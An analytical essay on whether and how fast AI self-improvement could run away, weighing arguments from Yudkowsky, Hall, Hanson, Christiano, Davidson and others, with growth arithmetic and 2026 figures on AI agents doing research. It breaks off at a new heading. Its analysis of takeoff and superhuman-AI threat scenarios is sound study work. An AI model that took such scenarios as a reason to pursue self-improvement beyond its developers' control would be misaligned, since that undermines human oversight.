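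The same arithmetic helps explain why earlier automation caused no runaway. Suppose machines do their share of the work almost instantly, and people do the rest at normal speed. When machines do half the work, the project goes twice as fast. At 90 per cent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few per cent of the work, so decades of partial automation without a runaway don't rule out a runaway once machines do all of it.

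Critics can reasonably reply that taking people out of the loop might expose the next slow part. Computers already do well over 99 per cent of the calculations that engineers would once have done by hand, but this has not made chips improve a hundred times as fast. Engineers moved on to harder designs, and the factories still took years to build. Tyler also calls it a fallacy to infer from unchanging human brains that the explosion hasn't started, because networks of people and machines design today's machines, and those networks are getting better. He is right that a network improves even when one part of it stays fixed, but that part can still limit the rate of improvement.

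Yudkowsky calls the reasoning he objects to "precedented, therefore harmless". His example is arguing that society could cope with a supernova because it has coped with hydrogen bombs. Likewise, a loop inside a computer might run so much faster than one that passes through human conversation that experience with the slower loop would be no guide to the faster one. The supernova example shows only that a precedent can mislead. To show that companies and science are a misleading precedent, Yudkowsky needs the claim that brains are the main bottleneck.

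The record of science is harder for Yudkowsky to explain away, and he broadly accepts Chollet's description of its recent progress. He blames bureaucracy, which he would not expect to hamper a single AI, while Chollet blames the growth of knowledge, which forces researchers to train for longer and work in narrower fields. Yudkowsky answers that this, too, is a human weakness, because every newborn has to start learning from nothing. He allows that physics may be running out of accessible discoveries, which would slow an AI as well. The number of scientists rose enormously during the twentieth century, so if progress really was linear, each scientist was contributing less and less. How far this counts against an intelligence explosion depends on how much of the decline came from the limits of human scientists and how much from the problems getting harder.

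### Growth has sped up before

Another reply disputes the premise that existing systems have never shown runaway growth. Chollet claims that self-improving systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice", and Yudkowsky answers that a graph of world economic output refutes this. Over long periods, output has grown faster than exponentially, since its doubling time has shrunk. According to Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, the first doubling after the year 0 took about 1,000 years, and the next ones took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years.

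In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fitted a model to two million years of such estimates. He divides the period into three modes of roughly exponential growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied world output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson writes that output now doubles about every 15 years, some 60 times as fast as under farming. This implies that farming economies took about 900 years to double.

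Hanson thinks this pattern weakly suggests that a new mode might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. If the next mode were again 100 times as fast, a doubling time of 15 years would fall to about 55 days. In *Testing My Growth Model* he predicts that the economy will double every month or faster, after a transition of less than five years. The timing is based on how much output grows during each mode. Growing by a factor of a few hundred takes eight or nine doublings, and Christiano lists six between 1765 and 1995. If industry began around 1765 and each doubling after 1995 takes 20 years, the eighth would finish in about 2035 and the ninth in about 2055.

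These accelerations weaken an argument on each side. They weaken the argument from "no runaway so far", because a farmer in the year 1000 who had seen no runaway would have been wrong to rule out the Industrial Revolution. They also weaken the reply about unchanged brains, because the people who industrialised had much the same brains as the first farmers. A self-improving collective can therefore speed up enormously without better brains, and no single inventor caused the change by reaching a threshold. Hanson's next growth mode would transform the whole economy, which is the kind of explosion Vinding asks about, rather than the kind in the story of the artificial scientist.

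Such a change might be more abrupt if AI replaces human workers and existing industries than if it mainly makes them more productive. In Hanson's model, the Industrial Revolution was a smoother transition than the move to farming because industry added to farming, whereas farming had replaced hunting.

Critics can answer that the acceleration has stopped. In Christiano's list, the doubling that ended in 1975 was the quickest, the next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking even longer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* also finds that growth in the past half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend, though it argues that the longer record supports the possibility of radical increases. The slowdown is a particular problem for Hanson, who expected the doubling time to keep shrinking towards about six years. Vinding accepts that growth has accelerated sharply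 in the past, but he thinks recent figures for the economy and computer hardware are a reason to doubt that it will again.

The economist David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, is less sure that the slowdown means much. Earlier slowdowns each ended in a burst of innovation, and he thinks we can't know whether this one is different. The old figures are also poor, as Hanson himself says of the data on early farming and everything before it. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a participant who had published his own statistical model said that the data are too bad for fancy mathematics to be clearly better than a verbal argument. Three modes also give only two transitions, so I would not put much weight on a forecast of doublings in days. But two transitions are enough to show that long stretches of steady growth can end.

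### One machine against a civilisation

Yudkowsky also disputes Chollet's claim that no single AI could do what took a whole civilisation. If that were true of every problem, he says, no machine could have beaten the world's best chess players, who had centuries of play to draw on. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch by playing against itself, and within three days it had surpassed everything people had learned about the game. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why an AI couldn't overtake human knowledge of how to do research in the same way.

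Vinding thinks stories like this leave out most of the work. The few days of practice came after decades of progress in hardware and years of work on the algorithm. The gain over earlier machines was also smaller than the gain over people. AlphaZero, a later version that also learned chess, won 28 of 100 games against the chess program Stockfish and drew the other 72. In Go, it won 60 games and lost 40 against an earlier program.

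Vinding is right about the history, but the history doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, who is asking what a machine could do after people have built it. A more serious problem with the Go example is that Go provides instant and perfect feedback. The rules determine who won, and a computer can play millions of games inside a data centre. An AI trying to improve AI research may need a long and expensive training run to find out whether an idea works.

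The AIs in these examples are also more capable than the first artificial scientist would need to be. AlphaGo Zero was far better than any human player. When Yudkowsky asks why an AI couldn't accomplish more than human civilisation, he imagines one with a larger brain than ours that runs faster and may be specialised in programming. Such a machine might well outdo a civilisation at building AI, but an AI that merely equals one researcher would add 0.1 per cent to the research staff of a laboratory of 1,000. It would cause an explosion only if something else were also true, for instance that it costs so little to run that the laboratory can have a million of them, or that it takes over the last job that only people could do.

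## The view that the threshold is a research community, and the reply from copying

Hall accepted that self-improvement could run away, but he thought it would take a community of artificial scientists, rather than just one, to start it. The usual reply is that anyone who has one artificial scientist can copy it, so the community would follow almost at once.

### Why Hall wants a community

Hall was arguing against a view fairly common among AI researchers, that it was a mistake to think a machine could improve itself indefinitely. They called this mistake the bootstrap fallacy. They had come to this view because the field had spent half a century trying to build programs that learn and improve themselves, and every program had stalled. Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko came closest, but they also stalled after a promising start.

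Hall says these programs lacked "universality", a level of learning ability at which a program can improve itself without limit. Human-level AI might lack it too, since a machine that can build its equal can't necessarily build something better.

He then looks for something that does learn without limit. Ray Solomonoff's mathematical theory of prediction can find every regularity in a string of symbols, but no computer can carry out the full calculation. Evolution is a better candidate because it kept producing more complex organisms, whereas the example of Lenat's programs suggests it should have stalled at single cells. His best candidate is science. Individual scientists learn slowly, have limited memories, grow old and die, but the scientific community has none of these problems and seems to have no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run.

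Most of those limits are biological, and an AI need not have them. Hall still wants a community because every learner has to be biased towards some kinds of explanation over others. A learner with a strong bias learns quickly where the bias is right and gets stuck where it is wrong. A scientist with perfect memory and an unlimited lifespan might become set in his ways. In a community, people have different biases, and sooner or later someone has the right one for the problem. Hall's example is Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field.

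This is a good reason to think that unlimited learning needs variety, but a weaker reason to think that it needs many individuals, since one AI might pursue several lines of thought under different assumptions. Hall allows that someone may find a more elegant mechanism than a community of human-sized minds. The argument is also about how far learning can go, not how fast, and a system that can learn without limit could still take centuries, as science has.

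### Two scales of intelligence

Hall returned to the subject in a series of essays for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. In *Singularity, part 5*, he traces the idea of runaway self-improvement to a confusion between two scales, IQ and the growing knowledge and sophistication of science. A scientist's IQ stays much the same through life, and the average among scientists may have fallen since Galileo's day because there are now so many more of them. Yet science has become vastly more capable, as each new instrument or method spread from its inventor to everyone else.

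Hall expects self-improving AIs to climb the second scale, though they might still need a minimum IQ to start. He cites the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought machines that build machines have a critical level of complexity. Machines below that level can only make simpler ones, while those above it can make machines more complex than themselves, and the process can become explosive.

The distinction is a useful correction to Russell's example of an AI that keeps raising its own IQ. But the two scales are separate for people because no scientific discovery raises a scientist's IQ. When an AI discovers a better way to train AIs, its developers can use that method to make the next AI cleverer, so in AI research, progress on Hall's second scale can produce progress on the first.

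Hall concludes that a self-improving AI will look much like the scientific community but run faster. On a graph of human knowledge over time, he writes, AI leaves the line unchanged and only alters the dates along the bottom. That speedup could still be worrying. He imagines a brain made of 100,000 very able minds, each running 100 times as fast as a person, and he maintains that people could in principle understand everything it discovered. Each year, it would do as much work as 100,000 such minds running at human speed would do in a century.

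### Thirty thousand researchers

Hall puts numbers on his view in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, using an analysis from a 2008 conference paper. He estimates that 1 per cent of Americans are scientists or engineers and that 1 per cent of those work in fields related to cognitive science, or about 30,000 people. He assumes that together they improve AI at the pace of Moore's law. Dividing that pace by 30,000 gives each person's contribution, 0.00002 a year.

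A single artificial scientist working on its own design would therefore improve by 0.002 per cent a year and need about 35,000 years to double its ability. Hall calls this "essentially flat" and thinks the AI would do better to work as an accountant and buy its improvements from others.

The division assumes that researchers' contributions add up. If the 30,000 duplicate much of each other's work, a lone researcher would achieve more than a 30,000th of the total, and if they depend on each other's specialities, a lone researcher would achieve less than that. The conclusion holds even if errors of this kind are large. Hall considers the possibility that 300 people, 1 per cent of his estimate, could sustain the same pace, in which case the lone AI would still need about 350 years.

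Hall next imagines that the 30,000 researchers create an AI as good as any of them, start 30,000 copies and resign. Their former salaries pay for the servers. The same money buys more computing each year, at the pace of Moore's law, and he assumes that the software improves at roughly the same pace. Together these double the growth rate. After ten years the copies do the work of about 5 billion people.

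The arithmetic is right if Moore's law means continuous growth at 60 per cent a year, which is what 30,000 × 0.00002 comes to. At twice that rate, research capacity grows by a factor of e<sup>1.2</sup>, or about 3.3, each year, and by about 163,000 over ten years. But this has computing power per dollar doubling every 14 months, and the result changes enormously with that figure:

| Doubling time for computing | Growth in research capacity per year | Human equivalents after ten years |
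|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 times | 31 billion |
| 14 months (Hall's implied figure) | 3.3 times | 4.9 billion |
| 18 months | 2.5 times | 310 million |
| 24 months | 2 times | 31 million |

Hall calls his growth rate an upper bound and expects bottlenecks to keep progress slower. He meant it as an argument against an overnight takeoff, and the argument works, since the research community grows by only a tenth in the first month. But that growth is still extremely fast, with research capacity doubling every seven months. Even in the last row of the table, the community grows a thousandfold within a decade. In Bostrom's terms this is a moderate takeoff.

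Nor is it really an upper bound. Hall keeps the software improving at the pace that 30,000 researchers achieved, although by the end there are 5 billion of them. Suppose instead that every human equivalent goes on contributing 0.00002 a year. If N is their number, then

dN/dt = (0.6 + 0.00002 N) × N,

where 0.6 is the growth from cheaper hardware and the other term is the growth from better software. Starting from 30,000, N becomes infinite after about 14 months. No real process would do this, but the difference between the two results comes entirely from one assumption. Hall's version is right if the problems get harder exactly as fast as the research workforce grows, and he gives no argument that they do.

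### Copying the first artificial scientist

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the copying reply in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that the hard part with computers is solving a problem at all, and that doing it fast and on a large scale comes soon afterwards. Raising and educating a person takes decades, but once a company has trained an AI, it can copy the finished "adult" onto as many computers as it has.

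They estimate that around 200,000 instances of GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released it. That is about the population of a small nation. They put little weight on this comparison because they don't expect one AI instance to ever be very similar to one person.

Hall had partly conceded the point in 2007, when he wrote that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build one that emulates the scientific community. But he thought that only the world's ten or so largest supercomputers could run a human-level AI at the time, and that one of them, working full time, would produce roughly one normal human intelligence. If the first artificial scientist needs a machine like that, it will be years before anyone can have 30,000 of them.

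How many copies a developer can run depends on how much computing power each one needs. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, estimates that training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it. If so, the computers that trained the first artificial scientist could run up to 1,000 copies at once. A thousand copies would double the research staff of a 1,000-person laboratory, which is a big change but far short of adding a new civilisation. Running more copies, such as the 200,000 instances of GPT-5, requires the much larger fleets of computers that serve customers.

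Some AI companies already run agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks) in numbers that Hall treated as fanciful. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on the internal platform Anthropic uses most. Hall's imaginary community was the same size. According to Anthropic's own index, its Claude models "lead" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that they complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. They work fully autonomously in none of the areas Anthropic measured.

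At OpenAI, agents put in 3.1 working days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Until June 2026, the people had worked more hours in total than the agents.

Given these figures, a developer would already be running tens of thousands of slightly weaker agents when the first artificial scientist was ready, and could immediately replace them all with the new model. The community would therefore form even faster than in the copying reply, where a single artificial scientist appears and then multiplies. But output would jump less, because the weaker agents would already have been doing much of the work.

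### What the copies cost

Copying an AI costs little, but running the copies can be expensive. In mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 for the median researcher and more than $1.75 million for the heaviest users. OpenAI's own costs may well be lower, but this computing runs agents that only assist researchers, and the heaviest users' agents already cost more than most employees.

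The computers also have other uses. In the Epoch AI newsletter *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply it. A company that assigns its chips to artificial scientists gives up revenue from customers. It may also have fewer chips left for the experiments those scientists need to test their ideas. If each copy needs a thousandth of the company's computers, running 1,000 copies would leave none for experiments.

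Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples allow for a delay. They say that for some years only the most powerful computers could recognise speech, process video or draw three-dimensional graphics in real time, though there "weren't very many such years". A two-year delay between the first artificial scientist and an affordable community of them would be short by historical standards, but long enough to rule out a takeoff within days.

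### Whether copies work as a community

Hall wanted a community because its members have different biases. Copies of one model were trained the same way, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured how much this matters by giving teams of up to 30 copies of a model a set of difficult questions. Each copy answered alone and then revised its answer twice after seeing what the others had written.

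Bertalanič and Fortuna treat the answers like a survey in which people from the same household tend to give the same reply. If ρ measures how closely any two copies agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for complete agreement, then N copies provide as much independent evidence as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

separate ones. When ρ is 0.5, 30 copies count as about 1.9, and no number of copies can ever count as more than 2.

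On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies gave answers no more varied than one copy's. They agreed almost completely (ρ was about 0.97) before they had seen each other's work. On mathematics problems with open answers, 30 copies that reconsidered their answers without consulting the others gave answers about as varied as those of six independent members. Debate reduced that equivalent number of independent members to 1.8. Debating copies corrected more errors than they introduced, but their teams did no better than teams whose members checked their own work.

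Two other studies of language-model teams had similar results. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) finds that two agents with different models, instructions or tools can match or beat 16 identical ones. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li and Gu (2026) had copies of one model work in sequence. Adding copies brought diminishing returns and could make the results worse, mainly because of the effort of coordinating them.

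This seriously weakens the copying reply but probably doesn't refute it. Bertalanič and Fortuna asked every copy the same question, whereas researchers divide up the work. Thirty copies can run 30 different experiments without needing to disagree. Shared errors matter more when the copies choose experiments and interpret the results, which is where Hall thought a community has the advantage over an individual. The models were also small, apart from a check with one of Google's commercial models, and a more capable model might be better at questioning its own assumptions.

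Tests on longer practical tasks give mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. A structure that doesn't suit the task makes the results worse, while a more capable model tends to improve them under every structure. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests systems of one to seven agents on computer tasks. Performance peaked at an intermediate size, and adding agents helped only if the underlying model was good enough. Even then, results varied so much from run to run that the researchers considered reliability the main obstacle.

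Groups of seven or 30 agents are far smaller than a group of 30,000. Bertalanič and Fortuna mention a study by Qian and colleagues in which gains levelled off as the number of agents grew past 1,000, but no experiment has tested a whole artificial research field. Human scientists also duplicate work and share fashionable errors, so the fair comparison for an artificial field is with real science.

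In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, only mixing different models raised the ceiling. A company could train several different versions of its artificial scientist, though each would take time and computing power. If one model were far better than the others, the company would also have to choose between using it everywhere and using a variety of models.

### A single jump or faster growth

In a different objection, which Tomasik reports, Hanson argues that faster minds might produce a one-time jump in economic output without a lasting increase in its growth rate. When a factory goes from one shift a day to three, its output triples but then grows no faster than before.

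Copying, too, could bring progress forward without speeding up growth. In Hall's calculation, starting with 300,000 copies instead of 30,000 brings every later stage forward by about 23 months but doesn't change the growth rate. Growth would speed up only if the copies' discoveries made further discoveries come faster.

Tomasik accepts that a single jump could still transform the world. Its size depends on how much progress the extra labour produces. He guesses that 10 to 50 times as much funding would speed up AI research at least tenfold. Other estimates of the effect of extra labour are lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* gives a rough guess that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic's estimate implies that they would have to work closer to 40 times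 as fast, which Redwood's author thinks is much too high.

If multiplying the labour by a given factor always speeds up progress by the same proportion, a thousandfold increase would make progress about 20 times as fast on Redwood's guess, and less than four times as fast on Anthropic's estimate. Both estimates are for speeding up each researcher. Extra copies working in parallel would probably achieve less, because some steps in research have to wait for the results of others.

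More output of one kind is also a poor guide to more research. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this made each researcher more than twice as productive, provided the code was as good as before, but he doesn't conclude that research output rose eightfold. (Others at METR disagree with his analysis.)

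### Whether weaker AIs could get there first

Developers can copy an AI before it equals a researcher, so a large group of weaker AIs might match a research community before any single AI matches one of its members. If an AI could do a fifth of a researcher's work at a hundredth of the cost, a laboratory could get 20 times as much of that work for the same money.

Tomasik comes close to this idea in his reply to Bostrom. He expects many slightly sub-human AIs to exist already when the first human-level AI arrives, and he thinks they could help people keep up with it. He compares picturing a human-level AI in today's world to picturing a *Tyrannosaurus* in a modern city.

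More copies can make up for lower ability if the weaker AIs are merely slow or careless, because the copies can share the work and check it. But they don't help if the work requires something that none of them can do, just as more chimpanzees wouldn't help in Hall's example. The finding that extra agents only helped above a minimum level of ability is some evidence for such a limit, at least on computer tasks.

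For now, AI companies get round this problem by having people do what the agents can't. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning makes up very little of what the agents write. So the first group to outdo today's research community, if it includes weak AIs, will probably include people too. It could be far more productive than the laboratories of a few years ago, but its human members would limit its speed. The first AI with all of a researcher's skills would matter mainly because the other AIs would no longer have to wait for people.

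## Thresholds proposed in place of human level

Human level is an awkward threshold, partly because AI abilities don't rise together. In an online exchange about takeoff (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky noted that our primate ancestors couldn't write computer programs, do exact arithmetic or inspect their own source code when they began to reason generally. The first AI to reason that generally could do all three from the start.

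An AI also doesn't need every skill that people use for a task. Go programs beat the best professionals despite misjudging some encircled groups of stones, a weakness that amateurs later learned to exploit. Similarly, an AI that is poor at judging which research ideas are promising might make up for it by testing all of them, if each test takes few resources. So human level may not be necessary for faster research, and it may not be sufficient if the AI is as slow and expensive as the researcher it matches.

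Many people expect everything to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI about as broadly capable as a person. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) advises them to name the specific milestone they think will trigger the change and explain why.

### Crossover

One candidate is Bostrom's crossover, the point where AI takes over from people as the main source of improvement. Tomasik expresses the usual reasoning in two equations. While people do all the designing, the intelligence of AI systems, I, rises by a constant amount c each year. Once AIs design themselves, it rises by kI each year, in proportion to their current intelligence, so growth changes from linear to exponential.

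Written this way, the change looks abrupt. But people and AIs would work side by side for a while, and the simplest way to combine their contributions is to add them:

dI/dt = c + kI.

Crossover comes when kI, the system's contribution to progress, overtakes c, the contribution from people. Progress is then exactly twice as fast as people alone would manage. If I starts at zero, the rate of progress at time t is c × e<sup>kt</sup>. This rate grows by the same percentage every year, before and after crossover, so crossover would not be visible on a graph of progress.

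Tomasik raises a different objection. He questions why the point where machines can understand and modify themselves should be special, since people already understand the code of present-day AIs and use that understanding to improve them. Improving something far less intelligent than yourself is usually easier than improving an equal, so if anything, AI should be improving explosively now. He compares today's AI to a company that is catching up with the market leader by copying its designs. Once AI catches up with people, it will have nobody left to copy. Its self-improvement might then be exponential but still slower, for a long time, than the linear progress people had been making.

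The point about copying is good, because current models learn largely from what people have written, and there are no writings by minds cleverer than ours. The claim about designers and their equals is weaker, because biologists are far cleverer than mosquitoes but can't design a cleverer mosquito. How easily a designer can improve something depends on how well they understand it and how quickly they can test changes, and an AI working on software might have the advantage in both.

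Tomasik thinks speed and copying are better arguments for a rapid takeoff. If an AI thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, and its output rose in proportion, it would do the work of 10,000 engineers. He expects the world to have far more AI developers than that by then, so even this AI would not bring about crossover until its owner had made many copies of it.

### Full automation of AI research

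Toner's first example of a specific milestone is fully automated AI research and development. The reason to expect a change there is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, which gives the general form of the earlier arithmetic about people in the loop. If machines take over a share x of the work and do it s times as fast as people, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − x) + x/s)

times as fast.

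| Share of the work automated | Machines 10 times as fast | Machines 1,000 times as fast | Machines instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |

Full automation is a threshold only if AI is already extremely fast at everything else. The right-hand column, which is the earlier case, suggests such a threshold because it assumes that AI works instantaneously, which no machine does. If AI does research 10 times as fast as people, automating the last 1 per cent raises the overall speed from 9.2 to 10 times the human rate, a change too small to notice. If AI is 1,000 times as fast, the same step makes research 11 times faster than before.

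Christiano doubts that the step would be so large even then. He expects that by the time people drop out of a process completely, they will have been improving its output modestly rather than slowing it down. This is plausible given how managers would act. If one human reviewer were making a laboratory run at a tenth of its possible speed, the managers would replace the reviewer with an AI that did the job somewhat worse. They would make such replacements one at a time, each when the delay began to outweigh the benefit of having a person do the work.

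Yudkowsky replies that this is a poor description of how cars replaced horses or how computers overtook people at Go. The answer probably depends on what the last human tasks are. A laboratory can hand a task over early if AI does it badly, but not if AI doesn't do it at all. If AI doesn't choose the direction of research at all, people could hold everything up until one new model removed the need for them.

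### Automation by degrees

The best-known model without any such step comes from Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find automation profitable and could reorganise their work within a year.

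Davidson ranks AI systems by effective compute, the amount of computing used to train them multiplied by the efficiency of the software. His best guess is that an AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20 per cent of them, though he thinks anything from 10 times to 100 million times is plausible. Developers can close the gap with better software, better chips or more money. As they do, AI takes over more of the research on software and chips and enlarges the economy that pays for the next training run.

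With his best-guess inputs, closing the gap takes about 12 years if AI does none of this work and about 5 years if it does. When he let all the inputs vary over their plausible ranges, the median fell to about 3 years. The gap closed in less than 10 months in a tenth of the simulations and took more than 12 years in another tenth. He expects it to take less than another year to reach AI that greatly surpasses people at practically every cognitive task.

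Davidson thinks that plentiful work of one kind can partly make up for scarce work of another, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that it can't. For instance, a laboratory that lacks people with a good sense of which experiments to run could run more experiments. On his best guess, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x), which is the most Amdahl's law allows, and by as much as 1/(1 − x)<sup>3</sup> if AI labour is unlimited. Automating half the tasks therefore gives between 2 and 8 times the output, and automating three-quarters gives between 4 and 64 times.

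If this is right, research could become many times faster while people still do a quarter of it, and full automation would come partway through the acceleration rather than starting it. But the exponent of 3 depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another, and Davidson calls his evidence on that only weakly relevant.

Automating all the thinking wouldn't remove every bottleneck either. Davidson assumes that some tasks need equipment, which neither people nor AIs can replace. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour with no extra equipment would multiply the world's output by about 6 and the pace of computer hardware research by about 100. In software research, the equipment is the computers that run experiments.

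The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the model in Astral Codex Ten, tried changing the inputs in its interactive version. The date of human-level AI moved easily, but the acceleration was hard to get rid of. He could remove it by assuming that extra researchers working in parallel add almost nothing, or that bottlenecks dominate completely. He thought neither assumption matched what economists observe, though he allowed that 100 million artificial researchers might be an unprecedented case. (He also thought in 2023 that the model's date for a surge in AI investment, around 2034, already looked far too late.)

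This makes acceleration look fairly robust, but it is little evidence about thresholds, because Davidson's model assumes that a little more effective compute always automates a few more tasks. Someone who expects a new kind of AI to work far better than deep learning, the method behind current models, will reject that assumption, and changing the model's inputs won't resolve that disagreement. Davidson acknowledges that the model leaves out sudden advances. He adjusted its results by eye, partly to allow for them, and put the chance of a takeoff of about four months or less at 10 per cent.

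A gradual takeoff can still be fast. Alexander compares Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the one next to it.

### Yudkowsky's critical point

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) bases the threshold on the return an AI gets when it uses its thinking to become better at thinking, rather than on human level. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The reaction's growth depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows by itself if k is above 1, but dies away if k is below 1 unless an outside source keeps supplying neutrons.

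Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass this point between its 56th and 57th layers of bricks. His team controlled it with neutron-absorbing rods, then pulled one out a little at a time. After each earlier pull, the neutron level rose and settled at a new height. After the last pull, k was only 1.0006, but the level kept doubling every two minutes and had grown about 16,000-fold when the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

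Yudkowsky describes three futures for AI in these terms:

- **k below 1.** Each improvement makes the next one so much harder that self-improvement fizzles out. Millions of artificial copies of a great scientist like John von Neumann would accomplish only a little more than one.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI adds to the steady growth of the world economy, and gradually raises its rate.
- **k far above 1, with quick returns.** The first AI to get sustained returns rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, and rapidly becomes vastly more intelligent.

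None of these conditions is defined by human level. An AI could lack many ordinary human abilities and still get large returns from improving itself if it were good enough at the parts of AI research that matter. Yudkowsky also finds it plausible that the first AI with general reasoning will be less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain, because it could combine that reasoning with superhuman skills learned from huge amounts of data. An intelligence explosion might therefore require far less than the full range of human abilities.

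The minimum is less clear. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky described the dangerous system as the first to keep improving with more computing power, "and/or" the first to acquire the real core of generality, "and/or" the first to get past a multiplication factor of 1. Different systems could meet these descriptions years apart. Only the last description is a critical point in the reactor's sense, and nobody knows how to measure the multiplication factor for an AI.

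### Does a slightly worse AI come first?

Christiano thinks there will be no critical point that matters. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving itself, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. If a system can transform itself in a day, years earlier there was a system that could have done so in a month, and that one would have started the process. He expects AI to overtake people at AI research when it is about as fast as they are, and he sees no reason this would happen only once AI can double its abilities in ten seconds.

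In his scenario, AI at some point makes people and AI together twice as productive at AI research, counting all the delays that occur in practice. AI might double the pace again in another six months, and then again in three. For any given kind of work, he expects AI's impact to take something like a year to double when it matches people's, rather than weeks.

Yudkowsky answers that a mediocre self-improving AI may come before a great one, but that this may not matter. An hour before the Chicago pile became critical, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. The machines the Wright brothers built before their Flyer weren't aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of the ideas and 10 per cent of the transactions. On this view, an AI with most of the right design may have almost none of the effect, and the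 mediocre self-improver may precede the great one by a month or even an hour. He adds that simple models of self-improvement behave very differently with a multiplication factor of 0.999 than with one of 1.001.

A multiplication factor just above 1 eventually produces a very different result from one just below 1, but this takes many generations. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, a factor of 0.999 per generation leaves about 370 after 1,000 generations, while a factor of 1.001 produces about 2,700. After 10,000 generations, there are probably no neutrons left in the first case and about 22 million in the second. By Yudkowsky's figures, neutrons go through more than 10,000 generations a second. If each generation of AI took a month, 1,000 generations would take 83 years.

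So a factor that creeps past 1 produces a slow start, as Christiano would expect. The result is sudden only if the generations are very short or the factor leaps well beyond 1. The Chicago pile illustrates the importance of timing too. It doubled only every two minutes because it depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late. If k had been 1.0006 without them, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, the late neutrons might be improvements that need new chip factories, and the prompt ones might be changes to software. (Yudkowsky warned in 2013 that he did not mean the reactor as an argument by analogy.)

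The other examples are harder to dismiss, since a machine that nearly flies doesn't do most of the job of one that flies. Christiano replies that a huge improvement is easier to get in something few people have worked on than in something a large industry has worked on for years. He attributes the leap in computer Go around 2016 to a large laboratory taking over a problem that individual programmers had worked on. By the time AI is close to taking over its own development, he expects investment in the trillions of dollars, with competitors trying every promising idea as soon as it might be profitable. He still expects small teams to make surprising leaps, but mostly when they start out behind the leaders.

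Yudkowsky thinks this credits the industry with too much foresight. Aeroplanes and atomic bombs both came from small parts of much larger fields, because the rest of the money went elsewhere. Someone could invest a billion dollars in an unfashionable kind of AI before anyone had tried investing a hundred million in it.

Christiano says that chimpanzees aren't useful because evolution didn't select for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be trying to make every model useful. Yudkowsky replies that evolution still produced a small change to an ape's brain that made mathematics, engineering and spaceflight possible together, so such changes exist and AI developers might come across one. Christiano's explanation weakens the chimpanzee example, but usefulness might still rise smoothly for years and then jump when somebody finds the equivalent change.

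In 2021 Christiano predicted "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, which would greatly speed up programming well before any takeoff. That is roughly what happened, and the acceleration that METR has since reported at Anthropic began before any AI could do a researcher's whole job. This supports gradual improvement so far, but Yudkowsky had not ruled that out. He said his more confident predictions were about what happens after AI leaves the human range, which makes his view hard to test in advance, as Christiano complained.

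Christiano does allow one route to a sudden takeoff. He thinks one would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day began. The threshold in that case would be the human decision to start using AI for this research.

### AGI as a non-event

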